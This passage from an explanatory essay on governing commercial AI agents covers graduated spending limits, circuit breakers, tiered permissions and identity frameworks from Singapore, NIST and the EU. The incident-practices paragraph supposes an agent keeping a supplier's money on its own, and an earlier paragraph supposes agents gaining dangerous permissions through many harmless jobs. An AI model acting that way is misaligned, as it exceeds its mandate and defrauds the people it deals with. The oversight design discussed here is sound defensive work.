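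Suppose the manufacturer limits a new supplier to 200 dollars per order and doubles the limit after every five orders that arrive as promised. The supplier must complete 25 orders before the limit reaches 6,400 dollars and it can receive a 5,000-dollar order. If every order is as large as the limit allows, it will have delivered goods worth 31,000 dollars by then. Stealing the 5,000 dollars could still be profitable, but it would take a long time, and most cheats would probably look for an easier target. The increases have to depend on the value of the orders as well as their number, because otherwise the supplier could reach the same limit by delivering 25 one-dollar cables.

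*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests automatic circuit breakers that cancel an agent's permissions throughout a delegation chain if its reputation suddenly drops or software detects suspicious behaviour. This would stop a hijacked agent quickly, but it would also give attackers a way to disable honest ones. If the circuit breaker relied on the plain average in the ERC-8004 registry, a competitor could shut down a supplier with one extreme rating. A sudden drop should therefore pause new orders until somebody has looked at the evidence, and the supplier should be able to respond.

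*Intelligent AI Delegation* does not test graduated authority, but some companies already use a simpler version. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step.

| Type of request | Share | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Low harm and fully reversible, such as a password reset | 60% | Complete it alone, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
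| Moderate harm, such as repairing a failed connection between programs | 30% | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| Serious and hard to undo, such as a change in security settings | 10% | Nothing |

Dayos sets the limits by type of request rather than by the agent's record. This is cruder, but it prevents an agent from gaining a dangerous permission by doing hundreds of harmless jobs well.

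### What governments have asked for

Singapore has gone furthest in describing what a company should do with its agents. Its minister for digital development launched a governance framework for agentic AI at Davos in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first in the world to give comprehensive guidance on deploying agents. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

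IMDA recommends that every agent have its own cryptographically verifiable identity and that a central system track all of a company's agents. Each identity should lead to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last option is safe only if the supervising agent itself leads to a person. The record should also show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user, and nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have.

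IMDA recommends human approval for payments and other irreversible actions. It also suggests monitoring how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule the agent, which could help reveal a reviewer who approves everything. Companies that buy agents should settle in the contract who is responsible for what.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. They proposed a project to apply existing sign-in and access standards to agents within companies. The project would initially leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not help the manufacturer assess the sensor supplier.

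In a later post on NIST's blog, *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on the blog in October with principles for managing those identities. The law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's agent initiatives are not binding regulations, but that its frameworks often influence what supervisors and government buyers expect.

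*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for handling significant actions that neither an agent's operator nor an attacker told it to take. They include keeping evidence, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government, and they apply mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices might apply if the supplier's agent kept the money on its own, whereas it would be ordinary fraud if the supplier's owner had told it to. The manufacturer would need the supplier's logs to find out which had happened.

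The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Companies that use them must assign oversight to people competent to do it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. The duty would not normally cover an agent that buys sensors.

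US intelligence agencies have a related problem with agents on their own networks. On 10 August 2026, Doug Cossa, their chief information officer, told a conference in Tampa that agents need a common identity system and that the government doesn't have one across its agencies. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026) described this as a possible need for digital "birth certificates" for agents, which seems to be the reporter's phrase. Cossa's office planned to start testing identity tools that autumn. The phrase is a little misleading, because a birth certificate records facts that don't change, but an owner can replace an agent's model or instructions at any time.

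Most of this official work concerns agents that an organisation runs or buys for itself, which is where the organisation already has the most control. It does little to solve the manufacturer's problem with an unknown supplier.

### The privacy cost of naming principals

If anyone could trace an agent to the person behind it, everyone the agent dealt with could learn a lot about that person. A personal agent that makes 40 enquiries a day leaves 14,600 records a year, which might include searches for medicines, a new job or a divorce lawyer. Two shops that see the same identifier can combine what they know. Companies would lose less privacy, since their registrations are usually public already, but a competitor could still use a manufacturer's enquiries to learn what the manufacturer plans to build.

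An agent can reduce this risk by using a different identifier with each counterparty and leaving its owner's name with an intermediary. The intermediary then holds a list linking identifiers to names, which thieves and governments would want. Splitting that link between two organisations, so that neither can reveal a name alone, would make abuse harder but would also slow down a victim with a legitimate claim.

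Preventing Sybil attacks requires even more information. Reid and colleagues mention "proof of personhood", which gives each human a single basic credential from which all of that person's agents derive their own. Existing methods rely on identity documents, phone numbers or payment cards and are hard to extend to everyone. People without such documents could lose access to agent markets, even if they have never cheated anyone.

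The buyer and the supplier in a sale don't always both need to identify themselves. A supplier that asks for 5,000 dollars in advance can disappear with it, so the manufacturer has good reason to insist on a name it could use in court. A buyer that pays in advance exposes the supplier to much less risk and can usually remain anonymous. For weather data that costs a few cents, neither side needs to know who the other is, because checking a name would take more effort than the possible loss is worth.
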